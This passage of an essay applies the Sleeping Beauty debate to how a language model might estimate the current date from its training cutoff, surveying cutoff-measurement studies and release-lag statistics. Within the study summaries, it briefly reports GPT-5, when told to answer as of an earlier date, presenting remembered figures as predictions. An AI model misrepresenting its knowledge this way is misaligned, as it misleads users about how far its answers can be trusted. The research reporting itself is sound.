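Titelbaum argues, without assuming that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely, that Beauty's credence in heads should fall when she wakes. Suppose the experimenters tell her on Monday evening what day it is. She then knows the day, as she did on Sunday, and has learned nothing about unchanging facts in between, so her credence in heads should be the same as it was on Sunday. But learning that it was Monday must have raised her credence, because it ruled out Tuesday, which is possible only with tails. Her credence on Monday morning must therefore have been lower than on Sunday. Double halfers reject this argument because they deny that learning the day raises her credence.

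Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, reaches a similar result by supposing that Beauty dreams. While she is dreaming, her credence in heads is one half. When someone wakes her, she can rule out that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, so her credence must fall below one half. With two further assumptions about her credences in the dream, it falls to exactly one third.

### What the rules cost

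Each row of the table comes from a general rule, and each rule has bad results in some cases. The shift rule, which gives the last row, would leave Beauty certain on Tuesday that it was Monday. Elga's answer comes from counting positions, where the agent gives every position that fits the evidence the full credence of its world and then rescales the total to 1. Lewis's answer comes from averaging, where the agent first divides each world's credence equally among all its positions and then conditions on the evidence. The world-by-world rule leads to double halfing because both worlds contain a Monday waking.

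Halpern gives an example in which counting wakings reverses a near-certain belief. Heads has a probability of 0.99 and leads to one waking, while tails has a probability of 0.01 and leads to 9,900 wakings. Before she goes to sleep, Beauty is nearly certain of heads and knows that she will wake up either way. If she counts wakings, she should be 99 percent confident of tails when she wakes, since tails gets a weight of 9,900 × 0.01 = 99 and heads gets 1 × 0.99 = 0.99. Schwarz similarly objects that counting would make people ever more confident, with no relevant evidence, in any theory of physics on which they constantly split into copies.

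Schwarz argues that the two sides are answering different questions. He agrees that Beauty's evidence on Monday, taken by itself, supports heads only to degree one third. But he asks how her Sunday beliefs should develop, given that whatever credence she adopts for Monday will return on Tuesday if the coin lands tails. The best credence in heads is one half if she averages the accuracy of her credences on the two tails wakings, and one third if she adds it up. Schwarz prefers averaging. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), he defends the underlying assumption that a rational belief need not match the present evidence. Ackermans argues that Schwarz's defense of halfing fails.

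The world-by-world rule does worst. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, considers a Beauty who wakes on both days whatever happens, again without remembering Monday on Tuesday. The experimenters toss one fair coin for each day and show her that day's result. On Sunday, her credence that the two coins will match is 1/2. Suppose she wakes and sees heads. Under the rule, she drops the world with two tails and gives the other three worlds 1/3 each. The coins match in only one of those worlds, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3, as it would have if she had seen tails. She could have predicted this fall on Sunday, but unlike the prisoner, she has no good reason for it. Counting and averaging both keep the credence at 1/2.

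Double halfing is also hard to accept when there are many wakings. If tails led to a million wakings and Beauty learned that this was her first, she would have ruled out 99.9999 percent of the situations she might have been in after tails. *Sleeping Beauty should remain pure* objects that her credence in tails would not change on Nick Bostrom's version of the view.

Bets do not settle which answer is right, because someone who holds either one can accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Schwarz describes someone who answers one third and accepts a bet on Sunday that pays $8 for heads and costs $7 for tails. On Monday they accept another that costs $9 for heads and pays $6 for tails, so they lose $1 either way. Someone who answers one half might accept a bet on Sunday that costs $12 for heads and pays $13 for tails, and then at each waking one that pays $11 for heads and costs $10 for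 tails. They lose $1 after heads and $7 after tails.

### Runs as wakings

A language model's runs resemble Beauty's wakings. Every run starts from the same weights, with no memory of any other run, so the model can't tell apart two runs with the same input, just as Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday. The number of runs is also uncertain. A developer may withdraw a model after one year or three, and a model that stays in service for three years will probably have many more runs. Asking how likely the longer service period is, given that a run is taking place, is like asking Beauty how likely it is that the coin landed tails.

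Steadfast halfing also has a counterpart in a model that shifts its credences forward from the end of training to "the next point at which information arrives". Such a model would conclude in every run that training had only just ended, which would be nearly right for the first laboratory tests but wrong for almost every later run. It would make Rip Van Winkle's mistake because it applied the shift rule to a case where one earlier state has millions of continuations.

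Unlike Beauty, who knows the date on Sunday and holds a definite credence then, a model has no such moment from its training. Schwarz's argument for one half depends on how Beauty's Sunday beliefs should develop, so it applies less well to a model. Beauty also knows the experimenters' plan, whereas a model has to guess how long developers keep their models in service and how heavily people use them.

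Runs also overlap, perhaps thousands in the same minute, which makes them more like copies of one person than like successive days. Titelbaum thinks this makes no difference. In his variant, the experimenters wake Beauty once however the coin lands, and after tails they also wake a perfect copy of her in an identical room. He thinks this story has the same structure as the original. Schwarz is more cautious about a traveler called Fred, whom a machine recreates on one moon if a coin lands heads and on two moons if it lands tails. Beauty still exists on Tuesday after heads but is asleep, so her being awake is evidence against heads. After heads there is no second Fred who might have failed to wake up, so Schwarz thinks Fred's evidence arguably supports heads to degree one half. If a developer withdraws a model early, its later runs never exist, like the second Fred after heads. The evidence-based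 argument for one third is therefore weaker for models than for Beauty.

The biggest difference is that the experimenters make Beauty's wakings identical, while most runs of a model receive text that no other run receives.

### When the evidence is nearly unique

Small differences between wakings can change what the world-by-world rule recommends. In Titelbaum's case of Technicolor Beauty, a friend rolls a die on Sunday night. If the result is odd, Beauty will see a red paper on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday; if it is even, the colors swap. Everything else is as before. When she wakes and sees red, she can reason that the chance of ever waking to a red paper was 1/2 if the coin landed heads and 1 if it landed tails, because after tails she wakes on both days and sees red on one of them. Multiplying each chance by the coin's probability of 1/2 gives 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so conditioning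 on worlds alone now gives heads a credence of 1/3, which is Elga's answer.

Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning generalizes this. Neal has people condition on the fact that someone has exactly the memories and perceptions that they now have, down to the last detail. The same approach works for a model. Suppose that a world contains N runs and that each has a small probability p of receiving a particular input, independently of the others. The chance that no run receives it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

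chance that at least one run receives it = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ Np, when Np is much smaller than 1

The approximation holds because the chance that at least one of N events happens is nearly the sum of their individual chances when two are very unlikely to happen together. A world with three times as many runs is therefore three times as likely to contain the input, so conditioning on the input favors that world by a factor of three. Counting positions gives the same factor.

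Take two equally likely hypotheses, a short service period with 100 million runs and a long one with 300 million. The world-by-world rule gives these results for three kinds of input:

| Chance that a given run receives the input | Chance that some run does: short service | Chance that some run does: long service | Credence in long service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (a common short question) | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.50 |
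| 1 in 100 million | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1 in a trillion (a long document) | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.75 |

The counting rule gives 0.75 in every row, so the world-by-world rule agrees with it when the input is long and specific. The "Bonjour" problem also disappears for such inputs. A long letter in French that perhaps one run in the world receives is nine times more likely to turn up somewhere if 90 percent of users write in French than if 10 percent do.

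This only works if the inputs are roughly independent. If a developer's automated test sends the same long prompt a thousand times, those thousand runs have about the same chance of including a particular input as a single run. The world-by-world rule then favors worlds with more distinct inputs, and the number of runs matters only to the extent that it correlates with the number of distinct inputs.

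Critics find the dependence on detail suspicious. A double halfer who will see a colored paper knows on Sunday that either color will lower her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3, although the color has nothing to do with the coin. Schwarz credits this instability challenge to Rachael Briggs. Titelbaum sees the paper's irrelevance as a reason to put Beauty's credence below 1/2 even without it. That seems the better conclusion for anyone who conditions on worlds, since every real waking includes such details.

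Averaging still disagrees with the other rules. It depends on the fraction of runs in a world that receive the input, and if that fraction is the same in both worlds, the credence in long service stays at 0.50 however unusual the input is. In Technicolor Beauty, the credence likewise stays at one half under Schwarz's rule. Very specific evidence therefore leaves only counting and averaging in disagreement. In this example their odds differ by a factor of three, the ratio between the numbers of runs in the two worlds. If the number of runs is known, or is the same on every hypothesis, the two rules agree, and both treat every run with the same input as equally likely to be the present one.

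Where they differ, the choice depends on how accuracy is measured. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton noted that one third gives Beauty the best expected total accuracy over her wakings, and one half the best expected average. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to give as few wrong dates as possible over all its runs should prefer counting, because a long service period contains more runs in which to be wrong. A developer who cares about the error rate over the model's service period, however long that turns out to be, should prefer averaging. Counting seems more natural for a working agent, since each wrong date can make somebody miss a deadline, and a low error rate does not make up for that.

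## What models know of their cutoff and what year they assume

Researchers have measured how accurately models place their own training cutoff, and which year they treat as current when nobody gives them the date. Most models place the cutoff too early. A model can also state one year while its verb tenses imply another, and telling it the date usually corrects only the stated year.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

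A model may know different sources up to different dates. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) use the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model really knows a given source. To find it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the month with the lowest perplexity marks the version the model knows best.

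As expected, models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. Another open model, RedPajama, predicted versions from mid-2019 best, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

The training data is public, so the researchers could search it for the cause. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of web pages at intervals. A crawl from 2023 contains many pages that nobody has updated for years, including copies of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016. Developers also try to remove duplicates, but their software misses texts that differ slightly, so an old version of an article can appear many times in the data and the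 newest only once. For example, the data of a third model, FalconRW, still contained two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers.

The Pile did not have this problem because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on the Pile without the duplicates, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff was earlier. This is good evidence for their explanation in open models. The same causes are likely in commercial models, but outsiders cannot inspect the data. Marc Marone, one of the researchers, says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team ran the test on some closed models but could not verify the results.

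Anthropic's reliable cutoffs allow for part of this gap. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* puts the reliable cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.5 six months before the end of its training data, but Anthropic's *Models overview* lists another model for which the two dates are the same.

### The cutoff that models report

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built the test *LLMLagBench* to compare three dates for each model: the cutoff its developer publishes, the cutoff the model gives when asked, and the date when its knowledge of the news drops off. They chose 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, that nobody could have answered reliably beforehand. One asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 2, and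 its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. An algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score dropped abruptly.

These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drops in measured knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
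| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April and August 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The date for gpt-oss is a month later than the one OpenAI gives. The January 2025 date for Claude Sonnet 4 is its reliable cutoff, but its training data runs to March 2025, so the model's own answer was almost a year too early.

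The full table lists the developer's cutoff date for 23 models. Seventeen of the models gave an earlier date than their developer did, six (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and four Llama models) gave the same date, and none gave a later one. The median error was nine months. A correct answer may show only that the developer trained the model to give the date or put it in the prompt.

The pattern is weaker when stated cutoffs are compared with measured knowledge. Nine of the 35 models in the table, including all four Llama models, gave a cutoff later than their last measured drop in knowledge. A model can correctly repeat the cutoff date its developer gives and still have little knowledge of the final months before it.

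The early drops in the table are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps may correspond to separate stages of training. But fourteen models from nine companies have a drop in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage in the same month. A shared cause, such as the questions or the available web data, seems more likely. Refusals also complicate the scores, because a model that has learned to decline questions about recent events scores low even if it knows the answers.

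A model may also know about events after its published cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, whose published cutoff is October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it had no record of a meeting. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15. The paper cautions that the model could have guessed, because the press was discussing a November visit in October. It also notes that some developers' cutoff dates cover only pre-training, so examples collected later for post-training can contain newer information.

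Models judge their knowledge of individual facts no more reliably than they judge their cutoff. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one question the model chose a value from a short list, and in another it also indicated whether it knew the value or was guessing. To measure knowledge, they left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, so chance accuracy was about 27 percent. GPT-5 chose correctly 76 percent of the time but claimed to know only 38 percent of the values. It chose correctly for 61 percent of the values it said it did not know, such as Intel's closing share price in January 2021.

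Llama 3.3 had the opposite problem. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know values up to early 2023. LLMLagBench found the last drop in the model's performance in September 2023, more than two years after its accuracy on these economic figures fell to chance. The two tests use different methods, but the gap also fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a model has no single effective cutoff. Headlines probably appear in far more of the training text than month-end share prices do.

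### Why the errors lean early

A model's pre-training text is unlikely to state the model's own cutoff, because developers usually announce it after they have collected the text, but it may contain many statements about the cutoffs of earlier models. Both gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5, a small open model, gave their cutoff as September 2021, which was GPT-3.5's cutoff. They may have learned the date from published conversations with GPT-3.5, although Pęzik and colleagues did not test this.

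Thin coverage of the final months can also lead a model to place its cutoff too early, if it judges the cutoff by how much it knows about each month. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss also answers too early because post-training taught it to be very cautious about what it claims to know. An outdated line in a system prompt can have the same effect. A forum member who replied to dmarkin suspected this cause after reproducing the GPT-5.4 error.

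Most of these causes make a model's cutoff seem earlier than it is, so a model without a published cutoff date should place its cutoff somewhat later than it seems. Llama 3.3 shows that this does not hold for every model and subject.

### Two ways to measure the assumed year

Van Adrichem and colleagues compared two ways to find out which year a model treats as current when nobody gives it the date. In the first, they gave each model ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" and averaged the years it produced. They call this average the declarative current year.

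The second method uses verb tense. After the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was", and after "In 2040 there" it will probably continue with "will". For each year y, the researchers compared the probabilities of past-tense and other verbs. The associative current year is the first year for which

P(was or were after "In y there") < P(is, are or will after "In y there")

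They measured it in 13 base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. On average it differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years. It was early in eight models, exact in four and a year late in one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although the estimate for one model, OLMo2-7B, was then January 2029, five years too late. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years on the same models, but the comparison is not quite fair, because that method measures which version of Wikipedia a model knows best.

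Verb tense follows the cutoff because the model reproduces how people write about each year. OLMo2 is an open model from Ai2, so the researchers could count the tenses in samples of its training text. In the text from the second stage of pre-training, the tense after "In y there" switches at 2024. The smaller OLMo2 model switched at 2023 and the larger at 2024. In the first stage, the switch came at 2020 in the text and at 2021 and 2022 in the models. Thin coverage may also explain why most of the errors are early, because much of the past-tense writing about the last years before a cutoff was written after it.

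The declarative year has a different origin. After pre-training alone, the smaller OLMo2 model's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the larger model's averaged 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers, both models consistently gave 2023, the most common year in the examples.

To find out whether those years were the cause, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on altered examples. In one version they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which took out nearly all the years. The model then consistently gave 2021. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers agree with each other, but not to bring them to 2023. In eight other versions they shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount:

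| Shift | What 2023 becomes | Year the model states | Year its verbs imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| −35 years | 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| −18 years | 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| −15 years | 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| −6 years | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| +6 years | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| +18 years | 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| +35 years | 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| +200 years | 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

The stated year was always within a year of the target, but the year implied by verb tense matched it exactly only once. The direction of the shift seems to matter. With moderate shifts into the future, the implied year moved most of the way to the target, but with shifts into the past it stayed at 2020. One possible reason is that pre-training includes an enormous amount of text that uses "was" for 2005 and very little text about 2040, so a shift into the future has less training to override.

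### Telling a model the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues also put each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 in the system prompt, using a sentence that began "The current year is". A version of the smaller OLMo2 model that was trained with such a sentence throughout fine-tuning stated the year in the prompt for 94.6 percent of the targets, but the year implied by its verbs matched for only 1.7 percent. A version without that training stated the right year for 50.7 percent, and its verbs matched for 1.4 percent. The year implied by the verbs stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the year in the prompt.

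The results for two newer families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, were more mixed. The model names give the number of weights in billions:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
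| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Larger models did not do consistently better. In two of the smaller ones, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the verbs followed the prompt more often than the stated year did, so the stated year is not always easier to change. The scoring is strict, since a year that is off by one counts as a failure. Still, no model's verbs matched the prompt for much more than half of the targets, even in three Qwen models that always stated the right year.

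The two years also seem to depend on different processes inside the model. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in its internal activity, at the last part of the year written in the prompt, that largely controls the tense. Copying its value from a prompt with another year switched the verb to fit that year. They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year, because the parts of the model that mattered changed with the wording of the question. When they edited the model's weights to change the tense, the implied year came within six years of all eight targets, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year hit every target, but the verbs still implied a year between 2020 and 2023.

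The largest model in these experiments had 27 billion weights, and the fine-tuning and editing experiments used a model with one billion. Nobody has published the same test on the much larger models that now do most agents' work, and those models may handle tense better when they have the date. Most of the results also depend on one English sentence frame, but Van Adrichem and colleagues saw a similar switch near the cutoff with six other frames and with twelve sentences that put the verb before the year.

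Tests based on facts did not recover the year. When the prompt named an event instead of a year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the models mostly used the past tense even for events after their cutoff. The researchers also asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was correct at their cutoff 4 percent of the time and an older answer that had once been correct 81 percent of the time. So a model can use tenses that fit 2023 but name an Olympic host from many years earlier.

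### Months without a year

People often leave out the year because the listener can supply it. Someone who asks in March what happened in December normally means the December just past. The forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* describes how models answer such questions. GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" when asked the title question and told to reply in one word. It also answered that mammoths were still alive in December and that the Black population of Alabama was "Enslaved" in June.

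GPT-4.1 seems to assume a year that fits the subject. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on December 7 were Nazis, it gave "yes" a probability of 100 percent, compared with 20 percent for December 12. The author thinks this is because December 7 suggests the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was less likely to answer as a person would, but more likely to reply with something like "Unclear" or "Year?".

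The author suggests that undated training text is part of the cause, because it may not show which June a writer meant, but admits that this does not explain why the older GPT-4o did better than GPT-4.1. One commenter thought the prompts look like history exam questions, for which 1941 would be a sensible guess. Requiring a one-word answer also makes a model less likely to ask which year the user means.

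Another commenter could not reproduce the answers in Anthropic's Claude app, whose system prompt contains the date. The author had used the models without a system prompt and did few systematic tests, so the post shows that a model can answer a question about the recent past without using any assumption about the current year, but not how common the problem is. An agent asked to summarize the complaints received in June runs the same risk, and having the date probably reduces it.

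### Acting as if the cutoff were earlier

Researchers sometimes want a model to ignore what it knows about recent events. To test a forecasting method on 2019, for example, they need forecasts that don't use information from 2020. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a prompt that sets an earlier cutoff is enough, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The prompts worked for about 82.5 percent of direct questions about facts, such as who the US president was, and for about 70 percent of questions about words whose meaning had changed.

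Prompts telling a model to assume an earlier cutoff worked for only 19.2 percent of questions in which an event after that cutoff affected the answer but was not mentioned. A model told to assume a 2018 cutoff, for example, should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, since nobody then knew of the pandemic that would postpone them to 2021. Models usually gave the real outcome instead. Two models trained to reason at length before answering did better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70 percent of these questions and OpenAI's o3 on about half.

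Having a model restate its assigned cutoff before answering also helps. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), this raised GPT-4o's success from 50.5 to 64.6 percent on a filtered, more strictly scored set of the same causal questions. Telling it to think step by step lowered the figure to 25.1 percent, perhaps because the extra steps brought up later events. This may not contradict the reasoning models' good results, because those models learned to reason in training and the two teams scored the answers differently.

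Assigning a model a date can change what it says it knows without changing what it knows. Qian and colleagues told models to answer as if it were the last day of the month before the one in the question. The share of facts for which GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy only fell from 76 to 75 percent, so it was presenting remembered figures as predictions. Under the same instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often, up from 37 to 46 percent, and its accuracy also changed little.

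### Whether either year is a belief

A model might answer "2026" when asked for the year, because its system prompt gives that year, but continue "In 2025 there" with "will be", as if 2025 were still in the future. This does not necessarily mean that one of the two years is what the model really believes.

The year implied by a model's verb tenses is, on its own, a poor candidate for the model's belief about the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a switch of tense in simple word counts of the training text, and word counts don't have beliefs. The tenses could be part of a belief if they changed along with the model's other behavior when it learned the date, but in most of these models they hardly changed.

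The year a model states better meets Perry's criterion for belief, which is readiness to say the sentence that expresses it. The stated year also changes in response to evidence, at least when that evidence is a line in the system prompt. But a model fine-tuned on shifted examples will state the year 2223 while still using verb tenses that fit 2022, so its answer looks more like a memorized reply than a belief about the present.

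Lewis's definition is more useful here because it depends on what a state does. People who write last year's date on a form in January still believe that the new year has begun, since they correct the mistake when they notice it and plan by the right calendar. Similarly, a model could have the wrong verb habits and still count as taking the year to be 2026 if it used 2026 in its searches, deadlines and judgments about what has already happened. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured none of these. The prompted-cutoff experiments suggest that an assigned date often governs direct answers but not conclusions that depend on the date indirectly, so for many models there may be no single year that explains everything they do. Anyone checking an agent should therefore look at how it uses the date as well as the year it states.

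The probability a model gives to a year may not be a sensible estimate of how likely that is to be the current year. After fine-tuning, the two OLMo2 models gave 2023 average probabilities of 60 and 52.5 percent when the prompt contained no date. 2023 was almost certainly not the current year in any of the runs, although it was the correct year for the models' training cutoff, since their data ran to December 2023.

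## Estimating the date from the training cutoff alone

With nothing in its input to show the date, a model can still do better than OLMo2, which settled on the year its training data ended. It can start from its training cutoff and add the time that normally passes between a model's cutoff and one of its runs:

current date = training cutoff + release lag + time since release

The cutoff and the release lag are the same in every run of a model. The time since release varies, so the model should spread its credence over the whole service period, in proportion to how much people use it at each point:

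credence that the run falls in a given month = runs in that month ÷ runs in the whole service period

If people use the model evenly, the average run takes place halfway through the service period.

### How long lags and service periods last

The table below covers ten models that developers have withdrawn or will soon withdraw. For three other models, it gives only the lag. Most of the withdrawal dates come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the one for Gemini 2.0 Flash comes from AI Tools History Archive's *Google Gemini 2.0 Flash models*. Pęzik and colleagues list several release dates. For some Claude models, the table uses the date in the model's full name instead. Lags run from the end of the cutoff month unless the developer gives an exact cutoff day.

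| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Withdrawal | Lag (months) | Service (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 1, 2023 | August 2024 | January 2027 (scheduled) | 10 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 6 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 6 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | February 2025 | June 2026 | 7 | 16 |
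| Claude Haiku 3.5 | July 2024 | October 2024 | February 2026 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | September 30, 2024 | August 2025 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 10 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 2 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 2 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | November 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 3 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 4 | 12 |
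| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | | 10 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | | 6 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | April 2026 | | 2 | |

The thirteen lags average about five and a half months but vary a good deal, even within one company. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* gives the same January 2025 cutoff for every Gemini 3 and 3.1 model it lists, so the lag grew with each release. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same cutoff when it came out in May 2026, more than fifteen months later.

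The ten service periods average seventeen and a half months. *Knowledge Cutoff Is a Silent Production Bug* (2026), an engineer's article on tianpan.co, gives a consistent estimate: teams typically run a model for one to two years before a major change. Its estimate for the lag, six to eighteen months, looks too high, because six of the thirteen lags are under six months and none is much over ten.

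The table probably makes service periods look too short, because it leaves out models that are still running. Anthropic promised to keep Claude Haiku 4.5 until at least October 15, 2026, and in early December the model was still active, with no withdrawal announced. Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave February 2026 as the earliest shutdown for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which lasted until June. A model can also stay in use after its developer withdraws it. Amazon's cloud service sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, and OpenAI lets some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Some models last much longer than any in the table. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled a version of GPT-3.5 for shutdown on October 23, 2026, five years after the model's September 2021 cutoff.

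### A worked example

Suppose the release lag is six months, use is even, and the service period is equally likely to be 12 or 24 months. These round numbers are close to the averages in the table. The average run takes place 6 months after release if the service period is 12 months, and 12 months after release if it is 24. If the two possibilities keep equal weight, the expected time since release is

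0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 months

and the expected date is 15 months after the cutoff.

But the longer service period also contains twice as many runs. A model that weights the possibilities by their number of runs gives the longer one a credence of 2/3, and the expected time since release becomes

1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 12 = 10 months

which puts the expected date 16 months after the cutoff. The two calculations follow the averaging and counting rules from the Sleeping Beauty dispute, so in this case the dispute is worth one month. For a model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026, the expected date is the end of September 2027 under one rule and the end of October under the other.

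The spread around these dates is much larger than the difference between them:

| Months after the cutoff | Equal weight | Weighted by runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15 | 16 |
| Median | 14 | 15 |
| Middle 80 percent of runs | 8 to 25 | 8 to 26 |
| Standard deviation | 6.2 | 6.6 |

The median is the better single estimate if the penalty for an error grows in proportion to its size, and the mean is better if the penalty grows with the square of the error. The lags in the first table have a standard deviation of about three months. If the lag is independent of the service period, the variances add, so including uncertainty about the lag raises the standard deviation in the right-hand column only from 6.6 to 7.3 months.

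The two rules do not always agree so closely. Counting gives each possible service period S a weight proportional to S, so its expected time since release is the mean of S² divided by twice the mean of S. Averaging gives half the mean of S. Subtracting one from the other leaves

difference = variance of the service period ÷ (2 × mean service period)

In the example, the variance is 36 and the mean is 18, so the difference is one month. The difference becomes much larger if the model allows for a small chance of very long service. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that service lasts 18 months and a 1 percent chance that it lasts 20 years at the same level of use. The expected run is then about 10 months after release by averaging and about 22 months after release by counting. A model that counts runs therefore needs a realistic view of how use declines as models age.

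### Changing the assumptions

Use probably declines once newer models are available. OpenAI's list of retirements describes one group of older models as having "declining usage", but gives no figures. If use falls in a straight line from release to zero at withdrawal, the average run comes a third of the way through the service period instead of halfway. The expected date in the example then moves to 12 months after the cutoff if the model weights the possibilities equally, or 12.7 months if it weights them by runs.

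The decline may be slower than that, because changing models takes work. Anthropic advises developers to name a specific model version in finished products so that behavior stays consistent, and such a product keeps using the old version until somebody changes it. According to tianpan.co, many third-party products in early 2026 still used a model with an October 2023 cutoff by default. A model may also gain users for months after its release. If use rose steadily until withdrawal, the expected date would be 18 or 19 months after the cutoff.

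Brief interruptions in a model's service barely change the estimate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the model's release date as June 9, 2026. The company suspended access three days later and restored it on July 1. If use were even across the rest of a one-year service period, the suspension would make the average run only nine days later.

Open-weight models need a different calculation because their developers cannot withdraw them. OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, thirteen months after its cutoff. Nobody knows how many people run it each month. If its use halved every year, the average run would be 12 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 17 months after release, or about 30 months after the cutoff, around January 2027. One run in ten would be more than 40 months after release, in December 2028 or later. An open-weight model should therefore allow for a much later date than a model its developer can withdraw.

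Some runs take place before release, while the developer is training and testing the model. Anthropic (2026) ran about 4,100 simulated sessions to look for misleading behavior in Claude Sonnet 5.5, and in another test ran Claude Haiku 5.5 through each of 54 scenarios 200 times. These numbers are tiny compared with the number of runs a popular model gets after release. Post-training may involve far more runs than these tests, because developers often have the model write many answers and then score them. If one run in ten took place before release, and those runs were spread evenly over the six-month lag, the expected date in the example would fall from 16 to 14.7 months after the cutoff.

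A developer who wants users to get correct dates can leave these early runs out of the calculation, since few people depend on a date given in a test. But the runs could still affect what the model learns. If the developer scores the model's date answers against the real date during post-training, every correct answer is a date before the model's release, and the model may keep giving such dates after release.

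### When the model places its cutoff too early

These calculations start from the true cutoff. If the system prompt gives the cutoff, the model should normally use that date. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, says the end of January 2026. Otherwise the model has to rely on its own impression, which is usually too early, by a median of nine months in LLMLagBench. It should correct for this before adding the lag:

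current date = apparent cutoff + correction + release lag + time since release

A model whose knowledge seems to end in September 2025 would add nine months to get June 2026, and then 16 more to get October 2027. Without the nine-month correction, it would get January 2027.

Nine months is too much for some models and too little for others. The gpt-oss models, for example, give their cutoff as September 2021, almost three years too early. A model can catch this kind of error by trying to recall later events. If it can describe several things that happened in the spring of 2024, its cutoff cannot be September 2021.

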